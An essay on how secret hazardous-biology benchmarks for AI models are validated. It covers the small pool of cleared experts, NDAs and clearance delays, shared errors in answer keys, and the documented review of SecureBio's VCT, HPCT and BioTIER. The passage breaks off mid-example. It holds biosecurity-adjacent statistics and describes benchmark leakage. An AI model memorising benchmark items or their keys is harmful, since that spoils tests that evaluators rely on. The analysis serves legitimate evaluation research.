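# Trusted validators of hazardous biology test questions: how few there are and what their agreement shows

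## What a validator checks, and why the questions are kept secret

Companies that build large language models test them for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. The most common kind of test is a benchmark, a list of questions with known answers, scored by the share the model gets right. Companies act on these scores. In 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would give real help to people with only basic technical training. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of eight AI companies' biology tests, Ho and Berg (2025) report that the model's abilities in biology were the main reason for the stricter protections.

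Some of these questions are public. Others are secret, but someone still has to check that their marked answers are right. This validator must know the subject well and, because the material may be dangerous, be trusted by the test's owner. Few people meet both conditions, and many of them trained together, work together or wrote the questions. Outsiders cannot see the secret questions, so they can only rely on the validators' approval of the answers.

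### From draft to score

An item is one question together with its marked answer. Take an invented and harmless one:

*A student grows a common line of human cells in a flask. The cells stick to the bottom, and the liquid that feeds them (the medium) contains a dye that turns from red to yellow as the liquid becomes acidic. On Friday the cells looked healthy and covered half the bottom. On Monday the medium is yellow and cloudy, and many cells are floating. Mark each statement true or false.*

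- A. Bacteria in the flask would explain both the colour and the cloudiness.
- B. A yellow medium by itself proves that the culture is contaminated.
- C. Mycoplasma, a very small kind of bacterium, usually leaves the medium clear.
- D. Antibiotics in the medium would have made contamination impossible.
- E. Fresh medium will make this culture fit for use again.

The author drafts an answer key (true, false, true, false, false) and writes down a reason for each answer. B is false, for instance, because overcrowded healthy cells also turn the medium acidic.

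Validators then check that the item is sound and its key correct. Ideally, each works alone and answers before seeing the draft key. Suppose two of them match the key and the third marks A as false. She correctly points out that mycoplasma are bacteria too and, if C is true, would not explain the cloudiness. A majority vote would have kept this flaw, but the author changes A to "Fast-growing bacteria such as *E. coli*", and the item enters the test. A model then receives the question without the key and marks the five statements, and a program compares its marks with the key. If only a full set of five matches earns credit, blind guessing succeeds one time in 32.

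*BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same process for a real, non-hazardous bioengineering test. Research groups wrote 380 multiple-choice questions and explained why each option was right or wrong. The head of each group reviewed its items, a central team checked the answer keys, and most items went through at least one or two rounds of revision before 21 models answered them. Experts from across the groups then audited the 20 items that the fewest models had answered correctly and 20 that every model had, without knowing which were which. They flagged 21 of the 40, two for removal and 19 for revision.

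The coordinators had picked the 40 questions for their extreme results, and "revise" can mean clumsy wording as well as a wrong key, so half is not the error rate of the whole test. Still, all 40 had already passed two layers of expert review. Many tests are never rechecked this way. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, points out that answer keys are frozen at release and that later tests copy them, including their errors.

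### Two reasons for secrecy

A withheld item is a test question that its owner keeps from the public, either because it could help someone cause harm or because publishing it would spoil the test.

The cell-culture item could not help anyone do harm, but an item about a failed step in work on a dangerous virus could, because the answer key and the reasons behind it amount to a small piece of expert advice. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, therefore recommends that developers leave sensitive details out of public reports and show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute.

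Test writers can also limit the hazardous information in their questions. *ABC-Bench* (2026) is designed to measure skills that could serve an attacker while including as little of this information as possible. The makers of WMDP, a public test with 1,273 biology questions, filtered out sensitive information before release, according to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025). This approach seems to make the questions less relevant. Ho and Berg found that WMDP's questions often resemble a science quiz more than real laboratory work.

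The other reason is that models learn the answers, because published test questions end up in the enormous amounts of text developers train them on. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a check on four base models, which have had only their first, broad round of training. The experimenters gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then produced other questions from the same test with their answers, in one case including a typing error from the original. Counting only exact matches, it reproduced 34.6% of GPQA-Main, a graduate-level science test. The other three models reproduced none of that test. When the experimenters gave no credit for reproduced items, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first of the four to last.

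*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five forms of contamination, and keeping a test set private addresses only one of them. Companies also leave out details that could hardly help an attacker. Ho and Berg note, for example, that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 gave thresholds for a trial of bioweapons planning but not the range of possible scores. The same report included a private test of 33 questions on bioweapons. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a reader cannot tell whether those questions ask for simple facts or for something harder. The paper recommends that developers publish one example item, partly redacted if necessary.

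### What the public would have caught

In October 1980, about 830,000 American high-school students took the Preliminary Scholastic Aptitude Test. One item showed two pyramids, one with a triangular base and one with a square base, whose other faces were all equilateral triangles of the same size. Students had to work out how many faces the solid would have if the pyramids were joined along a triangular face. The official answer was seven, because the pyramids have nine faces in total and the two joined faces disappear. Daniel Lowen, aged 17, noticed that two pairs of the remaining faces lie in the same plane and each pair forms a single face, which leaves five, as Math Lair's *Errors on the Mathematics Section of the SAT* explains.

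The Educational Testing Service, which ran the exam, had only just begun to let students see the answers. In *Daniel in the examiners' den*, the Christian Science Monitor asked whether the error would ever have been corrected without that change. The correction raised the scores of almost a quarter of a million students. In *Pyramid Power*, Wainer (1981) analyzed the responses of almost 830,000 examinees and concluded that even detailed analysis would have given no clue to the error, so someone had to see the marked answer and disagree with it.

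The same thing happens with public AI tests. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) re-checked samples from a widely used general test and found errors in 57% of the sampled virology questions. The answer key was wrong for about a third of them, often on easy questions, perhaps because someone had garbled the answers while copying them from a textbook. FutureHouse, which builds AI research tools, judged about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in another public test, Humanity's Last Exam, to be wrong or misleading. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Scale AI, one of the test's makers, later did its own check and put the error rate at 18%. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) have since published a repaired version.

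These figures do not carry over to withheld tests, whose owners may check more carefully. But the people who found the errors could examine the questions without anyone's permission, which they would have needed for withheld items.

### Four questions for one validator

"Please validate this item" can mean at least four things.

A validator may have to decide whether the answer key is right. The cell-culture item has a ground truth, a correct answer that doesn't depend on opinion. A biologist could check it by looking at a drop of the medium under a microscope, trying to grow bacteria from it, and changing the medium to see what happens.

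A validator separately checks whether the key is the *only* right answer, which is easier to miss. Gema and colleagues had their checkers ask first whether the question was clear, then whether exactly one answer was valid, and only then whether the key matched it. The pyramid item shows why this order makes sense. After Lowen's correction, a graduate student, Lawrence Denenberg, proved that yet another option was defensible, as The Harvard Crimson's *Student Finds Third PSAT Answer* reported, and the testing service refused to give credit for it. For true-or-false statements, the equivalent check is whether each mark is correct under every reasonable reading. Statement A failed this check. The check also has a ground truth, because once someone spells out a reading, the facts determine whether the statement is true under it.

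A validator judges whether an item matters for risk, and experts can disagree. One might argue that the cell-culture item matters because people who grow viruses need living cells to grow them in. Another might reply that any biology student knows this material, so a model that knows it adds nothing. Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, cut more than 7,000 candidate items to 1,010, partly by judging whether each could show that a model gives an attacker real help. Trials in which novices do harmless laboratory work with and without AI can narrow such disputes, but settling them would take an experiment with actual attackers, which nobody can run.

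Last, a validator checks whether the item is too dangerous to share. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorted biology prompts into three tiers of hazard and required expert reviewers to reach consensus on each prompt. It describes the boundary between risky and acceptable knowledge as a gradient. Consensus is a good way to choose a cutoff on a gradient, but there is no correct cutoff for the experts to discover.

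So an "approved" with no explanation is hard to interpret. It might mean that three virologists worked out the answer and got the same result, or that three security specialists thought the topic was important and never questioned the answer key.

### Three people, one textbook error

Agreement is how often validators give the same answer or verdict, whether or not it is right. Suppose three validators are asked how many full turns a small circle makes as it rolls once around the outside of a circle three times as wide. They all use the rule they remember from school, dividing one circumference by the other, and answer three. The draft key also has three, so the item passes with perfect agreement, even though the correct answer is four.

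The answer is four. The question appeared in a 1982 sitting of the Scholastic Aptitude Test, and the correct answer was not among the five options. The exam's owners explained in Education Week's *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (1982) that the rule holds for a circle rolling along a straight line, and that the trip around the large circle adds one more turn. Anyone can check this with two identical coins. By the rule, a coin rolled around the other should turn once, but it turns twice.

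Three validators guessing at random would probably have disagreed, and their disagreement would have been a warning. These three agreed because they shared the same mistaken belief. This is a shared error, meaning a mistake that several validators make on the same item more often than chance would produce. A common safeguard does not catch such errors. McCaslin and colleagues include it in their sample wording for a good report, which describes a test whose makers asked two further experts to check the items and threw out those on which the experts disagreed. This usefully removes ambiguous items, but the rolling circle question would pass. The remaining items would also show full agreement whether or not their answer keys were correct, because the makers had removed all the others.

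### What a wrong key does to a score

If the answer key for a test of 100 true-or-false statements has ten errors, a model that answers everything correctly scores 90. A less accurate model that makes the same ten errors as whoever wrote the key, perhaps because both learned from the same textbooks, scores 100.

Real tests show both effects. Gema and colleagues compared ten leading models of the time on their virology sample. The models scored between 55% and 60% on all the questions, and between 86% and 93% on the questions without errors. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1 moved from 16th place to a tie for first. That jump means little, because only about 43 questions were free of errors and each was worth more than two percentage points, but the overall rise in scores is too large for one or two questions to explain.

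Image tests show more clearly that a wrong answer key can both deny credit for right answers and give credit for wrong ones. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), the best of 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5% when the scorers accepted corrected labels as well as the old ones, a method that can only add credit. When wrong old labels stopped counting, the same model rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because it gained credit for 26% of its former errors but lost credit for 13% of its former successes, where it had named things not in the picture. A test can therefore have many wrong keys even if correcting them barely changes the total score.

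Developers use scores on tests of dangerous knowledge to help decide what safeguards a model needs. If wrong answer keys make a model look stronger than it is, the developer may restrict it needlessly, and legitimate researchers lose a useful tool. If they make it look weaker, the developer may release it with too little protection. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state in advance which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a worrying ability. In their hypothetical example, a score below 60% counts as strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting. Six of the ten models in the virology comparison scored below 60% on the uncorrected questions. That test measured general knowledge, and nobody proposed the 60% threshold for it, but wrong keys could affect the result of a secret test in the same way.

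The second mistake is probably worse. Ho and Berg argue that a low score on a biology test is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous because answering questions is much easier than making a weapon. If so, developers have most reason to rely on low scores, but a wrong answer key can give a low score to a model that knew the answer.

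## How many people are both qualified and trusted

An error in a secret test's answer key remains until someone with access notices it. The pool of people who could notice is everyone both qualified to validate withheld items and trusted to see them. No register of this pool exists, so any estimate has to start from proxies, which are counts of other groups that include people outside the pool and omit some of its members.

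### Counting the neighbours of the pool

Select agents are the dangerous pathogens and toxins that US law regulates, such as Ebola virus, anthrax bacteria and ricin. Anyone who wants access to them needs government approval. At the end of 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program had approved 8,902 people and registered 230 organisations to hold the materials.

Approval is weak evidence of expertise. It is based on a check in which the FBI searches electronic records for disqualifying facts, such as a serious criminal conviction or illegal drug use. The FBI found 18 ineligible people in 2024. Passing the check does not require any knowledge of virology. A technician who feeds infected animals needs the same approval as the scientist who designed the experiment, but may not be an expert on the virus.

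Many of the 8,902 don't work with human viruses, because the list also covers toxins, livestock diseases and a bacterium that wilts plants. Shipments give a rough idea of how few people work with any one virus. Of the 231 transfers that the Federal Select Agent Program approved in 2024, 13 included Ebola virus, eight Marburg virus and three Nipah virus. Shipments understate activity, because a laboratory can work for years from its own frozen stocks, but with only three Nipah transfers in a year, it's unlikely that there are thousands of Nipah specialists.

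The same count leaves out people who belong in the pool, including scientists working abroad and former laboratory heads whose three-year approval has lapsed. It also leaves out virologists whose viruses are not on the list, which includes certain hybrids of SARS-CoV-2 and the first SARS virus but not ordinary SARS-CoV-2. The approval is for handling pathogens, and someone who has not done laboratory work since 2019 might still be good at reviewing questions about them.

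Approval to work at biosafety level 4, the highest containment level, is a narrower proxy. Only eight of the 230 organisations had it in 2024. Five belong to the federal government, two are academic and one is a private non-profit, so a good share of the American scientists with this experience ultimately work for the federal government. But a lot of relevant virology happens at level 3, where 181 organisations had approval, and other countries also have level-4 laboratories.

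There are only impressions of how many people work on AI and biology together. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews by a careers-advice organisation, one biosecurity expert said that "only a small cohort of experts worldwide" had spent more than a few hundred hours on the subject. Another thought it had no established experts yet. The interviews date from before mid-2024, and the field has surely grown since. Even these people are not necessarily qualified for all of a validator's tasks. Someone who has thought hard about how attackers might use AI can help decide whether an item matters for risk, but may not know whether the marked answer about a virus is correct.

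The US government has millions of people in trusted positions, but very few of them know any virology. According to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances, the government continuously monitors about 984,000 contractor staff in such positions. They are roughly a quarter of everyone in the monitoring scheme, which puts the total at nearly four million. People who are both trusted and qualified have long been scarce. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Bioscience and the Intelligence Community* (2007) records the testimony of David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who sat on a panel advising military intelligence. In 2005 he told Congress that intelligence agencies had recruited relatively few biologists, gave them huge portfolios and often moved them to other work. Their knowledge quickly went out of date once they had left the laboratory.

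### From thousands to a handful

Suppose a test's owner wants to validate one withheld question about a laboratory technique used with one family of viruses. The owner could reasonably start with the 8,902 approved people. In the table below, only that number is real, and every percentage is an assumption chosen to show how the pool shrinks.

| Requirement | Assumed share of those remaining | People left |
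|---|---|---|
| Approved for select agents | (starting point) | 8,902 |
| Works with the right virus family | 5% | 445 |
| Knows the technique well enough to judge an answer | 20% | 89 |
| Has used it at the bench recently | 60% | 53 |
| Is willing to validate | 30% | 16 |
| Is available when the owner needs the check | 50% | 8 |
| Has permission to see the item, or can get it in time | 50% | 4 |

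The technique and the bench work have separate rows because knowing about a virus is different from knowing how to work with it. Vogel and Knight (2014), in *Analytic Outreach for Intelligence*, describe a workshop at which Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past bioweapons programmes, stressed tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people can't fully write down. She added that large technical projects depend on teams, so no one scientist holds all the necessary knowledge. Even a famous virologist serving as a validator may therefore have to guess at a step that a colleague always did.

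The result of four is too sensitive to its inputs to serve as an estimate. If every percentage in the table were half as large again, 46 people would remain, and if every percentage were a third smaller, the expected number would be less than one. Because the six fractions are multiplied together, small differences between plausible values for each can change the result a hundredfold. The size of the starting population matters less. If there were as many suitable people outside the US register as on it, the result would only double, to eight.

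The shares also depend on one another, because each applies only to the people who remain after the rows above, and those people aren't typical. For example, scientists who use a technique every week are more likely to have recent experience with it, but they may have less time to spare. Someone who already advises the government may be more willing and easier to admit. An owner who wanted a serious estimate would have to ask specialists.

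Despite this uncertainty, a test with many validators can still have very few for each question. An owner might recruit forty validators for a test that covers ten virus families and have only four who can judge any given question. If one of those four wrote the question, only three others can check it.

### Getting a clearance

The last row of the table covers several kinds of permission. To read an item that a government has classified, a validator needs a security clearance, which the government grants after investigating them. To read a company's own secret items, a validator may only need to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal what they have seen. Approval to handle select agents does not replace either one.

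In the United States, an agency begins the clearance process by collecting the applicant's information. Investigators then look into the applicant's background, officials called adjudicators decide whether to trust the applicant, and monitoring continues afterwards. More than 100 agencies take part, but the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does about 95% of the government's background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. If the reader works for a contractor, federal regulations (eCFR) require the government to find the contractor eligible before any of its staff can see classified information. A testing company new to government work therefore can't simply hire a virologist and apply for one clearance.

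The wait for a clearance is long, though it has come down. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) shows that the fastest 90% of high-risk cases, the category that includes Top Secret clearances, took 148 days from start to finish in January to March 2026, down from 205 the quarter before. The council projected about 146 days for April to June, against a target of 75.

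An average that leaves out the slowest tenth of cases understates the wait. Outside validators will usually be contractors, so a better guide is probably the DCSA averages that ClearanceJobs reported, which cover all contractor cases. A first Top Secret clearance took 243 days on average, and a first Secret clearance took 197. More than half of each wait came after the investigation, while adjudicators made their decision.

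Even official figures need some caution. GAO found that 86% of the timeliness figures it checked from mid-2024 were inaccurate, and concluded that much of the data the government published for 2020 to 2024 understated the waits. Agency officials say they have since corrected the main error in the calculation.

Most new government workers don't wait this long to start. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) reports that about 80% can begin on a preliminary decision, although only around half of agencies supplied data. A preliminary decision lets someone start a job, but a validator needs to see the classified item. An owner who wants an answer key checked before a model's release next month will turn to people who already have clearances.

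### Signing an NDA

The owner of the test chooses the validator and writes the NDA, with no government involvement and usually no investigation. The validator can sign it the same day unless a university's lawyers want changes. A company can enforce an NDA by suing, whereas leaking classified information can be a crime.

What a validator may say after the review depends on the wording of the NDA. One contract might let them state publicly that they reviewed the test and found errors in 10% of the items, as long as they reveal no content. Another might forbid them to mention that the review took place. Under either, a validator who thinks an answer key is wrong can tell the test's owner but can't show the question to an outside specialist to settle the disagreement. Validators with a security clearance face the same restriction on classified items, and their duty to protect those items continues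 after the work ends.

Suppose three validators approve a test question, a fourth objects, and the test's owner leaves the answer key unchanged. If the fourth validator's contract forbids discussing the review, the public may hear only that experts validated the test. Outsiders would have no way to find out whether the objection was correct.

### Who drops out

US rules bar foreign nationals from getting a security clearance. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* describes an exception, the Limited Access Authorization, which goes no higher than Secret, covers one programme or project and ends with it. ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens* adds that the authorization is for rare or urgently needed skills, and that the government must generally show that nobody with a clearance is available. The exception can therefore fill a gap in expertise, but it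 is badly suited to getting a second opinion, because if one American with a clearance knows the technique, it is hard to justify admitting a foreign expert to check that person's answer.

The select-agent rules are looser about citizenship. Seven of the 18 refusals in 2024 were for being in the country unlawfully, but foreign citizenship by itself was not a recorded reason for any of them. A foreign researcher may therefore be allowed to work with a virus in an American laboratory but not to read a classified question about it.

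Secrecy may also drive away people who would be eligible, though the evidence for this is weaker and comes from insiders. The Performance Accountability Council, which has no obvious reason to exaggerate, says that many qualified candidates have given up on government work because of the vetting, but it gives no number. Vogel and Knight quote an intelligence analyst who named clearances and the difficulty of finding suitable academics among the reasons few offices consulted outside experts, despite being officially instructed to.

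The desire to publish can also keep qualified scientists from becoming validators. David Franz, a former commander of the US Army's main infectious-disease laboratory, told the House Committee on Homeland Security in 2005 that scientists care more about discovery and publishing than about salary, while intelligence work offers little public credit. He said first-rate scientists who joined often became disenchanted. He was describing careers, whereas a validator might give up only a weekend. But a virologist who expects to publish on the same technique next year still has a reason to decline, because if their paper resembles a withheld test question, they may have to show that the idea was their own.

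It is plausible but undocumented that critics are excluded. A clearance decision is supposed to depend on whether a person can be trusted with secrets, so someone who thinks AI companies exaggerate biological risk could pass. NDAs have no such standard, so a company can leave its critics off the list without giving a reason. Critics can also refuse to sign to stay free to speak. Both choices would leave a pool that is friendlier to the company than the field as a whole. It is unclear how often either happens, and a company might instead recruit a critic to make its test more credible.

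Long waits may also lead test developers to reuse the same validators, since a new one might need five to eight months of processing and an existing one only a phone call. This is an inference from the incentives, and the processing times alone can't confirm it.

### The case for fewer readers

A good argument for restricting access is that every added reader could leak an item. Suppose each reader independently has a 1% chance of revealing an item, through malice, carelessness or a stolen laptop. The chance of at least one leak among *n* readers is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 4% for four readers and 33% for forty.

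The 1% figure is invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. At 0.1% per reader, forty readers are no riskier than four at 1%. The closest official record covers thefts and losses of select agents, to which thousands of people have access. The Federal Select Agent Program received no reports of theft in 2024 and nine of loss. One of the lost agents was later found, and the other eight losses were due to record-keeping errors. Leaks of information could be much more common than the reports of theft suggest, because an inventory check can reveal a missing vial but not a reader who repeats a question from memory.

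The harm from a leak depends on why the item is secret. If the only worry is that models will learn the answer, the owner can retire the item and write another. But if the answer would help someone build a weapon, the leak can't be undone, whereas an error in the answer key can be corrected at any time. So for the most hazardous items, an owner could reasonably accept some extra risk of error to limit how many people see them.

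Test items withheld only to keep them out of training data don't need as small a circle of readers as items that describe a dangerous procedure. An owner who applies the same strict limit to both gives up scrutiny for little safety. The tenth reader adds roughly as much risk of a leak as the first, but if all ten learned the technique in the same laboratory, the tenth is much less likely to spot an error that the others missed. An owner who must limit the number of readers should therefore choose them carefully.

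### Auditors would need the same people

Demand for validators may grow, because AI companies promised the White House in 2026 that they would bring in outside auditors, and a new Illinois law requires outside audits. How much it grows depends on how closely the auditors examine the biology. An auditor can confirm, without reading any test questions, that a company ran its tests on schedule and followed its own safety policy. To vouch for a biology score, the auditor would need someone who can tell whether the answer key is right.

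If a company and two auditors each wanted three validators of their own for the item in the worked example, they would need nine people, but only four remain in the example. The auditors would have to let more people read the item, accept less suitable validators, or rely on the same people who had already approved the answer key.

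## What published records say about how secret questions were checked

People who are not allowed to see a withheld question can still ask its owner who wrote it, whether the reviewers worked out their own answers before seeing the key, and what happened when they disagreed. The owner can answer without revealing anything about viruses.

Much of the public information is about tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Ho and Berg identified the three publicly described tests that appeared most often in AI companies' reports in 2025. They considered one of these, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), more informative about real risk than the other two.

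### The Virology Capabilities Test

A VCT question describes a laboratory problem, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that the organisation recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience (the average was almost six years), some of them at an American Society for Virology conference. In total, 68 experts submitted more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question in a double-blind process, and SecureBio dropped any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with images. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* gives the number of virologists as 57, so the two accounts may be counting different groups.

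In double-blind review, authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. This makes it easier to criticise a colleague, although in a small field a reviewer may recognise whose technique a question describes. An outsider who knows only that the review was double-blind can't tell whether the reviewers saw the marked answers before working out their own. The order matters because a reviewer who commits to an answer first will reveal any mismatch with the key, whereas one who starts from the key and the author's reasons only has to find them plausible, a test that a wrong key can pass much more easily.

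More than a third of the draft questions submitted were not released. SecureBio reports only the combined effect of review, editing and the web-search test, so this figure can't be read as a rate of disagreement. Some questions may have been removed because a layman could look up the answer, even though the answer key was correct.

The web-search test makes the questions harder to answer without experience, as SecureBio wanted, but it also removes the items whose keys an outsider could most easily have checked against published work. The remaining keys depend more on the word of the people who wrote and reviewed them. SecureBio acknowledges this, describing every scenario as a few virologists' consensus on the right way to solve a problem. It also mentions a few cases in which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' key, but doesn't say who turned out to be right.

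### From 322 questions to 279

VCT still had 322 questions when SecureBio assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In May, Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) used the 101 questions without images. The release of 24 July 2026 has 279 questions, 172 with images and 107 without, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection.

The total fell by 43, but the number of questions without images rose by six, so SecureBio must have done more than delete questions. It may have written new ones, or reworked some old ones so they no longer needed a picture. Reflection gives no reason for the change.

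Without a stated reason, SecureBio's removal of 43 questions isn't evidence that their answer keys were wrong. An owner may also retire questions because they have leaked, because every model now answers them correctly, or because the content is judged too hazardous. A short list of changes, with the number of questions removed for each reason, would show how many had errors without revealing anything dangerous.

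### Tests with thinner descriptions

SecureBio modelled its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) on VCT, and its *2025 in Review* lists the HPCT as a non-public test. A panel of experts chose the pathogens, including certain influenza viruses, coronaviruses and poxviruses, because of their potential for misuse. The July 2026 release has 100 questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* has only one sentence on how they were checked, which states that subject-matter experts developed and validated them all.

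SecureBio may well have followed the same procedure as for VCT. But few virologists know these viruses, so it was probably harder to find reviewers who hadn't also written questions.

The description of a test tends to get shorter each time someone repeats it. SecureBio takes several paragraphs to explain how it built VCT. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that supported the work, calls the test "expert-validated" in *Latest from the FMF*. Someone who reads about the test only in a company's report may learn even less.

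AI companies also have their own tests that outsiders have never seen, such as OpenAI's test of troubleshooting and tacit knowledge. Ho and Berg concluded in June 2025 that companies described most such tests in so little detail that readers mostly had to trust the results. They added that companies arguably have an incentive to under-report what their models can do. By their count, automatically marked question-and-answer tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Other things being equal, wrong answer keys would therefore have distorted Google DeepMind's assessment of its models the most.

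Marshall and colleagues summarise the verdicts in the companies' 2026 system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic applied its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4.8 but judged that the model fell short of the threshold for helping experts make novel weapons. OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for biology and chemistry, and Google placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level. The summary is one paragraph and covers only verdicts, so it would omit how the three companies validate their test questions even if the system cards described it, and it is not evidence either way.

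### Agreeing on what a model should refuse

BioTIER, the set of biology prompts sorted by hazard, has the clearest acceptance rule. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and entered the test only if the reviewers reached consensus. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote all 542 prompts. Seven of the BioTIER paper's nine authors wrote, reviewed and approved prompts themselves.

The reviewers reached consensus on what a model should refuse, which no laboratory result can settle. They decided it should refuse 398 of the prompts and answer the other 144, and Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that these classifications involve subjective judgment. The three rounds therefore can't show how often the same reviewers would agree on a fact about a virus, or how often they would be right.

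In one theme, most of the 52 models studied answered every prompt that BioTIER's reviewers thought they should refuse. Marshall and colleagues consider this a blind spot in the models' safeguards. They may well be right, but some developers may have chosen to let their models answer these prompts.

Marshall and colleagues report that three AI models agreed about 96% of the time on whether a response counted as a refusal. Their account of the human review includes no agreement figure.

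A dash in the table below marks a point these descriptions leave open. Fuller documents, including SecureBio's research paper on VCT, may fill some of the gaps.

| | VCT | HPCT | BioTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the items | 68 virologists | Subject-matter experts (number: —) | 15 experts with doctorates |
| How many people checked each item | "Other experts" (number: —) | — | Three rounds (number of people: —) |
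| Whether they saw the marked answer first | — | — | — (here, the author's view on refusal) |
| Rule for acceptance | — (SecureBio calls the answers a consensus) | — | Consensus |
| How often reviewers agreed | — | — | — |
| Corrections or removals | More than 500 drafts became 322 items, then 279 (number of wrong keys: —) | — | — |

The published records omit enough detail that very different procedures would fit the same description. Three virologists might each have answered a VCT item without help and matched the key, or two might have read the key and raised no objection. The missing details don't mean that anyone was careless.

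### Hard questions or disputed keys

SecureBio also gave virologists VCT questions in the areas where each said they were most competent. The virologists averaged 22.1%. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except language models and colleagues, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

One explanation is that the answer keys are correct but the questions are so hard that few people can match them. Another is that other competent virologists would dispute the keys, in which case many of the "wrong" answers are as good as the marked ones. Which explanation is right affects how to interpret the score of a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which got 52.0%, higher than any of the experts. If the keys are right, the model is better than the experts at this kind of troubleshooting. If the keys are disputable,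 it may only be better at predicting what a few particular virologists would say.

The average is low partly because an answer earns credit only if it gets every one of a question's four to ten statements right. Suppose a virologist has a 75% chance of being right about each statement, independently of the others. Her chance of getting a five-statement question right is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. With four statements it would be 32%, and with ten only 6%. So experts could average 22.1% even if they were right about most individual statements.

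In practice, answers to the statements aren't independent, since someone who spots why an experiment failed will probably get most of them right. This makes full marks more likely at any given level of accuracy, so the experts' accuracy on single statements may be somewhat lower than calculated.

But the 75% really measures how often the expert matches the key, and either could be wrong. Let *a* be the expert's chance of being right about a statement and *w* the share of statements that the key has wrong. If their errors are independent, they match with probability *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*w*. Very different combinations give the same result:

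| Expert is right | Key is wrong | Expert matches key | Expert matches all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0% | 75% | 24% |
| 85% | 14% | 75% | 24% |
| 95% | 22% | 75% | 24% |

In the first row, the keys are perfect and the questions are hard. In the last row, the experts are excellent and about 72% of the five-statement items contain at least one wrong mark. Both rows have the same average score, so readers can't tell from it which row is closer to the truth.

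Other evidence makes the last row unlikely. Zhang and colleagues also tested novices, who averaged 5.1% on VCT with the internet but no AI, while the experts averaged 22.2%. Virologists matched the answer keys more than four times as often, so the keys must reflect something that virologists learn.

GPT-5.5's score supports the same conclusion. If 72% of the items had faulty keys, only 28% would be sound, and to reach 52% the model would have had to give the faulty answer on at least a third of the faulty items. That would be very unlikely if the faults were slips by individual question writers, but possible if they were mistaken beliefs common among virologists, because the model would have learned the same beliefs from their papers. The high score is therefore better evidence against careless errors in the keys than against errors shared across the field.

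Experts also scored low on two similar tests, averaging 31.0% on HPCT and 32.5% on SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which has the same format and covers routine laboratory methods. This makes it less likely that something peculiar to virology explains the VCT score. Disputable answer keys could still explain it, because SecureBio made all three tests and a habit of writing debatable statements would affect each of them.

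SecureBio's interpretation is that individual experts are worse than it expected at identifying the expert consensus. This careful wording leaves open whether the consensus is correct.

The experts' answers to each statement would be more informative than the average. On a hard statement with a sound key, one would often expect experts to split, with some guessing. If nine out of ten give the same answer and the key has the opposite, someone should recheck the key, although the nine could still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues already used a finer measure for the novices, counting how many choices they would have had to add or remove to match the key. The same count for experts would separate near misses from complete failures, but it wouldn't show whether the experts or the key was right.

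Testing experts in groups could also help. *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended $37,000 for such a study of VCT in March 2025. If a group that discusses a question matches the answer key far more often than its members do alone, the members were probably missing knowledge that someone else in the group had. If the group reaches a firm answer that contradicts the key, the key may be wrong. Even if the group scores high, its members and the question's author could share a mistaken belief.

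### What a consensus rule removes and what it keeps

Suppose authors draft 500 items. The answer key is right for 440 of them, wrong for 40 because the author slipped, perhaps by marking the wrong box, and wrong for 20 because most specialists hold the same mistaken belief. Three validators answer each item without seeing the key, and the owner keeps the item only if all three answers match the key.

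We assume that each validator matches a right key 90% of the time and a key that is wrong because of a slip 10% of the time. On the last 20 items, we assume they match the wrong key 90% of the time because they share the author's mistaken belief. We also assume that, within each group of items, one validator's match doesn't make another's more likely.

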